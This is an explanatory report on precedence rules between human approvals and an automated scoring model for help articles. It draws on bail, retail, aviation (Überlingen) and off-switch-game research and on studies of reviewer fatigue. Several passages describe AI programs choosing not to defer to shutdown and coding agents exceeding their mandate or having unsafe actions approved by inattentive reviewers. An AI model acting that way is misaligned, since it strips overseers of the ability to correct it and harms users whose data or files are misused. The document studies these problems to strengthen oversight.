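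Other courtroom research gives mixed results, partly because the algorithms differ. In the work that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) simulated a machine-learning model and estimated that it could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. But Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that the Public Safety Assessment, a simpler tool that American courts use, was wrong more often than judges working alone, apparently because it recommended cash bail too often. In the first randomised trial in real courtrooms, which tested the same tool in 1,891 cases, judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70% of the time but made no fewer errors than judges who didn't see them.

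A court can't observe the outcomes of two different decisions for the same defendant, but a retailer of replacement car parts avoided this missing-outcome problem with a field experiment. Its software flagged products for removal from particular stores, and its merchants could override the software and keep them. For each of 4,397 products, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of those stores and the merchants in the other 85%. It could then compare how much the same product earned under each decision.

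The merchants' overrides reduced profit by 5.77% overall, but they raised it on products whose sales were still growing and lowered it on mature and declining ones. This is probably because past sales are a poor guide to demand for a product that is just catching on, while a merchant may know why people have started to buy it. If the retailer had looked only at the overall figure, it would have stopped the merchants from overriding on growing products too, where their overrides raised profit.

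### When the truth is itself a human judgement

Courts can count arrests and retailers can count profits, but counts like these don't measure much of what makes an article clear or software well written. For those qualities, the best available standard is expert opinion.

In an experiment published in March 2026, four maintainers of open-source software projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI models. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. The changes addressed 95 real problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to decide whether a change works. Most of the changes had passed those tests. The maintainers knew that the changes had passed, but not whether a person or an AI had written each one.

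To measure how strict the maintainers were, the researchers also had them review 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. The researchers therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted received an adjusted score of 50%. This adjustment reduced the gap between the models' acceptance rate and their pass rate on the automated tests from about 35 percentage points to about 24.

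The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after adjusting for how strict they were. Some of these changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem. The tests were more reliable when they rejected a change. The maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 of the problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected valid work, although audits of the benchmark have found more fault with its tests.

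The 24-point figure is for models from 2024 and 2025, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally respond to a maintainer's comments and try again. Current models with a chance to revise would probably do better.

The 68% figure matters more for a precedence rule, because it means maintainers turned down about a third of the work their own projects had approved. Some of this has innocent explanations, since standards may have changed after the original decision and the maintainers couldn't run their usual automated checks. They rated about 85% of the human changes as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable, so many of the refusals probably concerned finishing touches. With only 47 changes, the true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%. Still, if a company treats each approval as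 correct when it grades its model, it will count some of its editors' inconsistency as model error. It can estimate that inconsistency by putting some recently approved articles through review again without telling the editors which ones.

Experts agree even less when the question is harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) describes a study in which ten AI safety researchers rated 135 research proposals written by a model. At first, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, others agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement across all the revised scores was 49%, so discussion alone didn't help. But when a researcher felt strongly confident after a discussion, people who hadn't taken part in it agreed with her 68% of the time. A company that uses a panel to decide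 the correct answers could likewise ask panellists how sure they are, and set aside the articles on which nobody is sure.

The finished test contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers would match her choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time. The other models, including later ones such as Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, did no better than chance.

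The comparison makes people look somewhat better than they are, because the test leaves out the pairs on which the human judge was unsure. A "correct" answer is also only one that agrees with a single researcher, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have led to good research. But Baig and colleagues also found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, and that the models gave too much credit to proposals that neatly answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to. A scoring model for help articles could easily have both faults, and a company can test for the order effect in an afternoon.

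Training can improve a model's judgement considerably. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) tested whether models could pick which of two ideas a scientist had rated higher for novelty, feasibility or probability. The best ready-made judging model was right 49–55% of the time, depending on the criterion. A fairly small open model trained on scientists' ratings reached 62–69% in its biology and social science versions, which is higher than scientists' agreement with one another. A company that keeps its editors' decisions therefore has the material to train a better scoring model.

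Models also have trouble judging their own work. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its staff's real jobs, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds the results to the same standards as human work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% against those standards. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

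The catalogue's nightly job both scores articles and rewrites them. If the same model writes the replacement and then grades it, the grade may rise whether or not the article has improved. To check whether it has, the company should show editors the old and new versions side by side without saying which is which.

### When a person adds something

People are most likely to improve on a model when they have relevant information that it lacks. The better bail judges and the merchants with growing products fit this pattern. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* reports a similar result for salespeople, with a pricing model earning more in most cases but human judgement doing better for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients. Lee and colleagues cite research on a child-welfare hotline, where call workers were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even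 though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

Access to extra information isn't enough, though. The weaker bail judges had the same kind of report as the better ones but used it badly. When an editor disagrees with the model, it helps to ask what she knows that isn't available to the model. A reason that somebody can check, such as "changes made after the 25th miss that month's invoice", is much more useful to the company than "it reads fine to me".

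People also contribute when they apply criteria that no test captures. The maintainers could see when a change was needlessly long or ignored the project's conventions, which the automated tests could not detect. A link checker can't tell whether a page about missed payments will frighten someone who is already in debt. This advantage may shrink once somebody writes the criteria down. The researchers who ran the maintainer experiment thought that better instructions would probably fix many of the complaints about code quality. When an editor objects to an article, the company can add the objection to the model's instructions and measure again.

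Feedback on past decisions probably also helps, although the evidence is thinner. In one laboratory experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, ordinary people who learned after each prediction whether it was right predicted reoffending relatively well. People did considerably worse in experiments without that feedback.

In their daily work, judges and editors learn about only some of their mistakes. A judge hears about it when a defendant she released commits a violent crime, but she never learns which of the people she detained would have behaved well. Similarly, an editor hears about an approved article that draws complaints, but not about a sound draft she rejected. The test on 1,000 drafts reveals both kinds of mistake, so the company should send each editor her own results, including the good drafts she rejected.

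## Writing the rule for when the two disagree

Once the company has measured catch rates and false alarm rates on its own articles, it can work out how seriously to take a low score. This depends heavily on whether an editor has already approved the article, because editors reject most of the faulty drafts they see.

### How often a flag is right

Let p be the share of articles that are faulty, s the model's catch rate and f its false alarm rate. The model then correctly flags a share ps of all the articles and wrongly flags a share (1 − p)f. The chance q that a flagged article really is faulty is

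q = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

In the test on 1,000 drafts, the editor passed 885, of which 30 were faulty, so 3% is a reasonable value of p for approved articles. Suppose the company has since installed a new scoring model with the same 80% catch rate but a false alarm rate of only 10%, and runs it over the whole catalogue. Of the 20,000 approved articles, 600 are faulty, and the model flags 480 of them. It also flags 1,940 of the 19,400 sound ones, for a total of 2,420 flags, so q is about 20%. The editor was therefore right to approve about four in five of the flagged articles.

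Nobody has removed the bad articles from the other 80,000, many of which are old, so suppose 25% of them are faulty. The model flags 22,000, of which 16,000 are faulty, so q is about 73%. The model is no better at telling faulty articles from sound ones here than among the approved articles, but its flags are right more often because more of these articles are faulty.

An approval can therefore deserve priority even if editors are no better than the model at judging an article, because it is a second piece of evidence about the same text. A job that applies one threshold to all 100,000 articles ignores that evidence.

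### Leave it, overwrite it or ask again

The company can respond to a flag by leaving the article alone, letting the job overwrite it, or paying for a re-review. Let L be the cost of leaving a faulty article up, C the cost of overwriting a sound one, and r the cost of a re-review. Assume for now that a re-review always reaches the right verdict and that a rewrite always repairs a faulty article. Leaving the article then costs q × L on average, overwriting it costs (1 − q) × C, and a re-review costs r.

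If L and C are both $100, the average costs per flagged article are:

| | Approved (q about 20%) | Unapproved (q about 73%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave it | $20 | $73 |
| Overwrite it | $80 | $27 |
| Re-review, if r is $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Re-review, if r is $10 | $10 | $10 |

When a re-review costs $30, the company should leave a flagged approved article alone and overwrite a flagged unapproved one, even if the two have the same score. When it costs $10, the price of ten minutes of an editor's time at $60 an hour, the company should send both to an editor.

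Leaving an article is cheaper than overwriting it when q is below C / (L + C), which is 50% here. Re-review is worth paying for when the company is unsure enough about the flag. If re-review costs $30, that means q is between 30% and 70%. If it costs $10, the range widens to between 10% and 90%.

Editors may not have time for every re-review that is worth its price. At ten minutes each, the flagged approved articles would take about 400 hours and the unapproved ones nearly 3,700. If the editors can't do them all, they should start with the unapproved articles, because a $10 re-review saves about $17 there compared with overwriting, but only about $10 on an approved article compared with leaving the text alone. The company can also protect approved articles without paying for a re-review by leaving them unchanged.

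The table also shows that an accurate model can be useless. If a re-review costs $30, the company leaves every flagged approved article as it is, just as it would without the model. Liu and colleagues argue for judging predictive systems by the decisions and outcomes they lead to, since good predictions often fail to improve either. One of their examples is a Wisconsin system that predicts which pupils will drop out of school. An observational study suggested that the system had little or no effect on how the pupils did.

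### What changes the answer

The cost of a mistake varies widely between articles. If r is $30, re-reviewing a flagged approved article is cheaper than leaving it up when L exceeds about $150. For the article that tells customers to open a charger, L might be $10,000 or far more. At $10,000, leaving it up would cost about $2,000 on average, compared with $30 for a re-review.

C depends on whether anyone can undo the change. Suppose the job keeps no copy of the old text, and the article it replaced held the only written record of some billing rule. If C is then $1,000, overwriting a flagged unapproved article costs $273 on average, and re-review is the cheapest choice even if it costs $30. If an editor can restore the old version with one click, C might be only $20. Overwriting an approved article would then cost $16, slightly less than leaving it in place. Being able to restore the old version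 weakens the case for protecting approved articles, as long as somebody notices the bad rewrites.

That result also depends on rewrites always working. If they repair fewer than about 81% of faulty articles, leaving the approved article is cheaper again. For unapproved articles at the original prices, overwriting is cheaper than a $30 re-review only if rewrites repair more than 96% of the faulty ones, and the company would need to test that repair rate before relying on it.

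Re-reviews can also be wrong. Suppose they have the same error rates as the reviews in the 1,000-draft test, missing 30% of faults and rejecting 5% of sound articles. Counting those mistakes, a $10 re-review of a flagged approved article costs about $20, which is no less than leaving the article alone. The re-review is worth the money only if it is more careful than the original review. It helps to give the article to a different editor and show her the faults the model flagged.

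The reviewer and the model may also miss the same faults. In the test, the old model caught 80 of the 100 faulty drafts but only 20 of the 30 that the editor had missed. Both are likely to pass a fluent, well-organised article with one wrong step in it. For approved articles, the company therefore needs the model's catch rate on faults that an editor missed. If that rate is 40%, the model flags 240 faulty approved articles along with the same 1,940 sound ones, and q falls to 11%. A $10 re-review is then barely worthwhile, and the other 360 faulty articles go unflagged. Careless reviewing raises p, and therefore q. If 10% of approved articles were faulty and the model still caught 80% of them, q would be 47%.

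Finally, a nightly job has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each night's errors were independent of the last, a sound article would have a 52% chance of at least one false alarm within a week. By then the model would have flagged nearly all 600 faulty approved articles and more than 10,000 sound ones, and q would be below 6%. Real errors tend to repeat, so the true effect is smaller. A company can avoid most of this effect by ignoring a new score unless the text, the product or the model has changed.

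### The off-switch game

So far the company has done the calculation and imposed the result on the job. Researchers in AI safety have asked whether a program that did its own calculation would choose to defer to a person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a program whose only aim is to benefit a particular person, but which is unsure what would benefit her. The program can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it.

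Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. If the program acts without asking, the expected value is 7 − 6 = 1. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits and she always decides correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 7.

If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, she allows a good action 1 − e of the time and a bad one e of the time, so waiting is worth 7(1 − e) − 6e, or 7 − 13e. This is more than 1, the value of acting without asking, as long as e is below about 46%. That value is so low that even a poor judge improves on it. An editor who stops 5% of good actions and allows 30% of bad ones, as in the draft test, would raise it to 4.85.

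Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result for a person who never errs. Deferring to her is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the program's estimates allow that the action could be good or bad, because her decision is evidence about which it is. If she stops the program, its plan was probably bad, whereas a power cut caused by lightning would give no evidence about the plan.

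The argument for deferring weakens as the program becomes more confident. If it puts the chance of a good outcome at 0.95 instead of 0.7, deferring is better only while the human errs less than about 10% of the time, and at 0.99 the limit is 2%. Sometimes the program is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a program can also be confident and wrong, and then it is hard to correct, while making it doubt everything would make it useless.

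Later work generalizes the result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the program has and any pattern of human error, and finds that the program's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is fallible, the program will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. The paper recommends against building AI systems on models that don't account for uncertainty. A scoring model that returns only a 52, with no measure of uncertainty, has this defect.

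### Why a program might not defer

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) points out that a program that always follows orders can't do better than the person giving them. If she sometimes errs, a program that works out her preferences from her past orders and acts on them can do better. As it learns, it disobeys more often, until it follows only the orders that are right.

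That holds if the program has a correct picture of what people care about. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave some programs too few of the features that mattered to the person and others too many. The programs with extra features still did better than if they had always followed orders. The ones with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than if they had always obeyed. A scoring model without the support team's notes is also missing features, so it runs the same risk.

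Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The program obeys every order for a trial period and checks how often it would have done so anyway. If it would often have refused, it is probably missing something that matters to people and should keep obeying. With a trial of ten orders, a program with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were. A company can test a new scoring model in a similar way by letting it score for a month without affecting decisions, then reviewing the approvals it would have overturned. Milli and colleagues think programs should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

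The philosopher Sven Neth doubts that a program's uncertainty can guarantee deference. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), Neth imagines an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for a user called Alice. The assistant thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure she would like the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that it doesn't, because the assistant misheard her or she is fooling herself, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

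The limit was 46% in the earlier example and is 1.2% here because the assistant is more confident and a bad booking would do less harm. Either limit could be sensible if the program's starting beliefs are sensible. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly in advance. Neth objects that they now have to specify the program's beliefs about those preferences correctly, which is presumably just as hard. The stakes are highest when the program is considering an irreversible action.

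Neth adds that a program may not value information. The proof assumes that the program maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. A program designed to be especially cautious about worst cases can rationally avoid evidence that might mislead it. Even a program that values information can ask Alice, receive a no, and book the hotel anyway.

This is a serious objection to relying on a program's own reasoning to keep it under control. It matters less for the catalogue, because the company doesn't have to rely on the scoring model to defer. It can put the precedence rule in ordinary software outside the model, where the model's confidence can't affect it.

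### When each side knows something different

The off-switch game assumes that the person has all the relevant information that the program has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The program has information about which version its deletion code suits, but can't pass it on to her. All four combinations of code and system are equally likely. Matching code has a payoff of 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Code for 2.0 crashes a computer running 1.0, for a payoff of -5, while code for 1.0 merely fails on 2.0, for a payoff of -1.

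If the program always asks, the best she can do is say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average gain of 1. The average gain rises to 1.75 if the program asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, since little can go wrong with it. So a program can have good reason not to ask even when the person never makes a mistake. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information, an obvious remedy, sometimes makes it optimal for the program to defer less often.

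They find a simpler answer when one side knows everything the other does, or when one side can tell the other everything it knows. The side with both sets of information can then make every decision. This supports sending the catalogue's editor the model's reasons along with its score. If the model flagged the billing article because the release log mentions a redesigned page, an editor who sees that entry has the model's information as well as her own, so she should decide, at least if she reads it carefully. Asking her takes time and effort, though, and Garber and colleagues note that the original result holds only when asking for human feedback has no downside. In the example with +10 and −20, if asking subtracts 2, the error rate at which deferring stops being worthwhile falls from 46% to 31%.

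### When the machine comes first: Überlingen

Aviation has a well-established rule that an automated instruction outranks a human one. Large aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft and, if two are about to come too close, tells the pilots to climb or descend. If both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. Pilots also take instructions from air traffic controllers, which can conflict with the system's instructions.

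On the night of 1 July 2002, an air traffic controller and an automated collision-avoidance system gave a Tupolev airliner opposite instructions near Überlingen in southern Germany. The airliner, flying from Moscow to Barcelona, was on a crossing path with a Boeing cargo aircraft at 36,000 feet. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account, describes a controller in Zurich working alone at two workstations, with his phone lines and a visual conflict alert out of service. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Immediately afterwards, at 21:34:56, the Boeing's system issued an advisory to descend and the Tupolev's issued an advisory to climb. The Boeing's crew followed their advisory. The Tupolev's crew had already started down and kept following the controller, who repeated his instruction, although a copilot with no assigned duties on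 that flight twice pointed out the advisory to climb. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the advisories, killing all 71 people on board.

According to the BFU, the controller's instruction would still have prevented the collision if the collision-avoidance systems had not reacted. The systems' advice was also sound, since it would have sent the aircraft in opposite directions. The aircraft collided because one crew followed its system and the other followed the controller. So it can matter more that everyone gives priority to the same side than which side that is.

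The rules had not settled this. The Tupolev's operating manual prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, but it also called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions. International procedures left pilots free to use their best judgement. The BFU thought it was a mistake to give pilots that freedom at such a moment, because the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

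Two months after the collision, ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, wrote to governments about the problem. Its *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002) repeats advice from 1997 training material that pilots should follow the advisory if it conflicts with the controller's instruction. It explains that the controller may not know about the advisory, as the one in Zurich did not. A safety notice to pilots, reported by the aviation news site FlightGlobal, adds that the controller's radar updates more slowly and less accurately than the system on board. ICAO also warns that pilots can't resolve the conflict just by looking out of the window, because the aircraft they see may not be the one that caused the advisory.

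The UK CAA's current rule, *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, gives the machine narrow and brief priority. Pilots must follow the advisory immediately, even against the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must deviate from their path no more than necessary and return to the controller's instructions once the conflict is over. After a pilot reports an advisory, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports being clear. The controller also stops being responsible for keeping the affected aircraft apart and resumes that responsibility afterwards, so it is always clear who is in charge.

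Several conditions make this arrangement reasonable. An advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, which leaves no time for discussion. The system has fresher information about the other aircraft than the controller does. Its task is narrow, since it gives only vertical instructions to avoid another aircraft, and none below about 1,000 feet. Warnings about the ground or sudden wind changes take priority over its instructions. Pilots and controllers also learn the rule before they need it, which is why ICAO told governments to make sure airlines' operating manuals matched its procedures.

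A quality score for a help article is very different from the instruction in the aviation case. The article may have been up for months, so it can usually wait a day for an editor to review it. The model often has less information than the editor, and "quality" covers everything from a dead link to the tone of the opening sentence. A test for dangerous instructions, such as those for the charger, is closer to the aviation case because it checks for one kind of fault, and someone could be injured if action is delayed by a few hours. But the model may know no more about chargers than the editor did, so the test justifies hiding the article but not rewriting it.

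### A precedence rule for the catalogue

The company could adopt a rule like this:

A low score alone never changes or removes an approved article. If the model flags one, the job puts it on the review list with the reasons for the flag, for a reviewer other than the one who approved it. The approved text stays live until that reviewer decides. If the model flags an article that nobody has approved, the job puts it on the same list, but if no reviewer takes it up within seven days, the job may rewrite it and must keep the old version. If a test on the agreed safety list finds a risk of injury, the job hides the article at once, approved or not, without changing the text. A reviewer decides by the end of the next working day whether to restore it.

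The rule treats a lack of response differently for approved and unapproved articles because about 20% of flags on approved articles are right, compared with about 73% on unapproved ones. In Baum and Laux's terms, the editor is a gate for the approved articles and a switch for the rest. Seven days is a guess, and the company should choose a period that its editors can keep to. If a re-review costs $30, the company should also leave flagged approved articles off the list unless a fault in them would cost more than about $150. It should not give permission to rewrite until it has checked that the rewrites repair faulty articles.

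A better model could justify a different rule, except where the approval rests on someone's right to decide. If 3% of approved articles are faulty and the model flags 80% of those, overwriting flagged approved articles does less harm on average than leaving them once the model wrongly flags fewer than about 2.5% of the sound ones. This assumes that overwriting a sound article is as harmful as leaving a faulty one, and that the rewrites fix the faults.

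## Making sure an approval reflects a real review

The precedence rule protects approved articles because only about 3% of them are faulty, and that figure depends on editors reading what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study suggesting that people who approve one thing after another often stop reading them. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task in which they had to answer an agent's requests for permission. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the routine requests. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

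The testers would have added very little to the automated check. The testers stopped only 6 commands that the check let through, while the check stopped 800 that the testers approved. If every command had needed to pass both, the catch rate would still have been just under 90%.

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so this compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the quickest to click. The automated check did equally well throughout.

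The study has limits. The testers worked in a test environment, where mistakes couldn't damage their own projects. They judged single commands, which takes seconds, whereas an editor might spend ten minutes on an article. Anthropic was also testing its own product just before making the automated check the default, and it gives no false alarm rates for the experiment. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

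Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

How carefully people review something seems to depend on what they are asked to approve. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its single permission requests. Attention doesn't explain the whole gap, since most single requests are harmless and a user may reject a sound plan because she wants something else. But a plan is also large enough for her to have an opinion about it. Approving a help article is more like judging a plan, so editors probably catch far more than 13.6% of faults, unless the system asks them to approve one changed sentence at a time.

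### What a careless approval is worth

Suppose editors review 2,000 drafts, of which 25% are faulty, the same share assumed earlier for the unread articles. The editors pass 95% of the sound drafts. The table compares careful editors, who catch 91% of the faulty drafts, with editors who catch only 13.6%, as the testers did. Applying the testers' rate to articles is only an illustration. The last row uses the earlier scoring model, which has an 80% catch rate and a 10% false alarm rate.

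| | Editors catch 91% | Editors catch 13.6% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound drafts approved, out of 1,500 | 1,425 | 1,425 |
| Faulty drafts approved, out of 500 | 45 | 432 |
| Share of approved articles that are faulty | 3% | 23% |
| Chance that a model's flag on an approved article is right | 20% | 71% |

When editors approve articles carelessly, 71% of the model's flags on those articles are right, compared with 73% on unread articles, so the approvals are almost no evidence that an article is sound. If a company let them override the model, most of the flagged articles it cleared would be faulty. With these figures, more than half of the flags on approved articles are right when editors catch fewer than about 64% of the faults.

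The calculation again assumes that the model catches the faults editors missed as often as it catches other faults. This assumption is more reasonable when the editors are careless than when they are careful. In Anthropic's study, the automated check caught 800 of the 910 commands that testers had approved, or 88%, which is almost the same as its overall rate.

### Why reviewers miss faults

One cause is habituation, in which people stop paying attention to something they have seen many times without anything going wrong. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about agents' permission requests. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. If a system stops asking an editor for approval because she approved forty articles in a row, it may be overlooking that she approved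 them because she was tired, not because she trusted it.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed a regular AI user who described the same process: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." They then gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks, and participants found and fixed it in only 28 of 71 such tasks. They did better when the previous task had failed visibly, fixing 12 of 24. When one trouble-free task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. That last figure comes from only six people, so it is only weak evidence of how quickly alertness fades.

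Reviewers also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a classic experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%. Targets are even rarer in many real screening jobs. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure well below 1% for cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

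Researchers disagree about the cause. People may come to expect that nothing is there, or stop searching sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that their attention drifts. Whatever the cause, a company that improves its drafting model may find that its editors get worse at catching the faults that remain. This is also a reason to send editors a short list of flagged articles, about 20% of them faulty, rather than ask them to reread the whole approved catalogue, where only 3% are. Reading an article is very different from scanning an image, though, so the effect may be smaller for editors.

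A displayed score can also mislead reviewers through automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a program's output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) that tested this bias in 27 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so expertise reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

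More recent experiments in other settings have shown smaller effects. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people did identification tasks with an AI adviser. When the adviser was wrong on an easy item, members of the public followed it about 18% of the time and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, about 8%. The admissions officers described earlier barely responded to the score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

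People may defer to advice from other people as readily as to advice from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice reduced accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human. An editor who sees a colleague's verdict before forming her own may therefore defer to it even when it is wrong.

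Automation bias is especially damaging to a rule that lets human approval override an automated score, because an approval is a second piece of evidence only if the editor reached it independently. If she approved the billing article because it scored 74, and the model now gives it 52, the disagreement is between two of the model's scores. The company would be giving the older score priority because she approved the article.

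Sometimes a careful reviewer misses a fault because the approval screen doesn't show it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks permission to send it. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request doesn't show that the user has forbidden sending this data. In the paper's experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Those who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests, while those who also saw the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's actions approved 32.5%.

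The same problem occurs outside the laboratory. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and counted failures of user review as a cause in 105. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, for instance because it included a script's name but not what the script would do.

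Reviewers also need time. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking. An editor with a target of 100 articles in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, half of what the catalogue's budget assumes, so she can meet the target only by reading less.

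Finally, a reviewer who can't refuse has little reason to look for faults. This claim rests mostly on argument. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers should not benefit from approving an output, and that employers should drop targets that reward volume over scrutiny. They offer these as design principles and don't measure how many more faults reviewers would catch by following them.

### Fewer and better-informed decisions

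If people get careless after dozens of small approvals, the obvious remedy is to ask for fewer, larger ones. The company can let a program handle dead links and show the editor a finished article with all its changes, so she makes one decision about the whole page. Anthropic's 39% and 3% rejection rates suggest this could help, but they come from ordinary use, where plans and single requests differ in many ways.

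Zhong and colleagues built a file system on this principle. It sets an agent's changes aside until the user has reviewed them together, and interrupts earlier only for sensitive access, such as an attempt to read a password file. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. This shows that batching takes less of users' attention, but not that they give the final review more attention as a result.

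One experiment suggests that reducing the number of approval prompts may not make people review them more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action individually. Another first set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of action, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. Yet the second group approved 66.8% of the excessive actions it was asked about, compared with 40.3% in the first group.

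People mostly chose "ask", so their rules only postponed decisions. Perhaps writing the rules also made them feel that the system had already screened whatever reached them. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment, which somewhat weakens the comparison. Even so, a company shouldn't assume that halving the number of prompts will double the care people take over each. It should be especially wary of a button that approves fifty articles at once, since an editor can press it without reading any of them.

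The evidence for giving reviewers better information is somewhat stronger. Hossain and colleagues tested a screen that had the same facts as the full log, plus a sentence stating what the pending action would do (for example, that the attachment contains raw invoice rows). Unsafe approvals fell from 32.5% with the full log to 24.2% with the added sentence, but with 20 people per group, the sentence may have had no real effect. Most of the improvement over the conventional prompt came from showing people the relevant history.

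It raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33 and lowered the approval rate for legitimate requests from 91.7% to 85.8%. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than is normal, so people who rarely see an unsafe one may do worse.

For a redraft of the billing article, the equivalent would be to show the editor the old and new versions side by side, with a summary such as "This version removes the warning about changes after the 25th." If she read only the new text, she might not notice the missing warning. The summary has to be right, because a confident but mistaken one could mislead her as easily as a score could. She should be able to click through to the sentence it describes.

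### Judging before seeing the score

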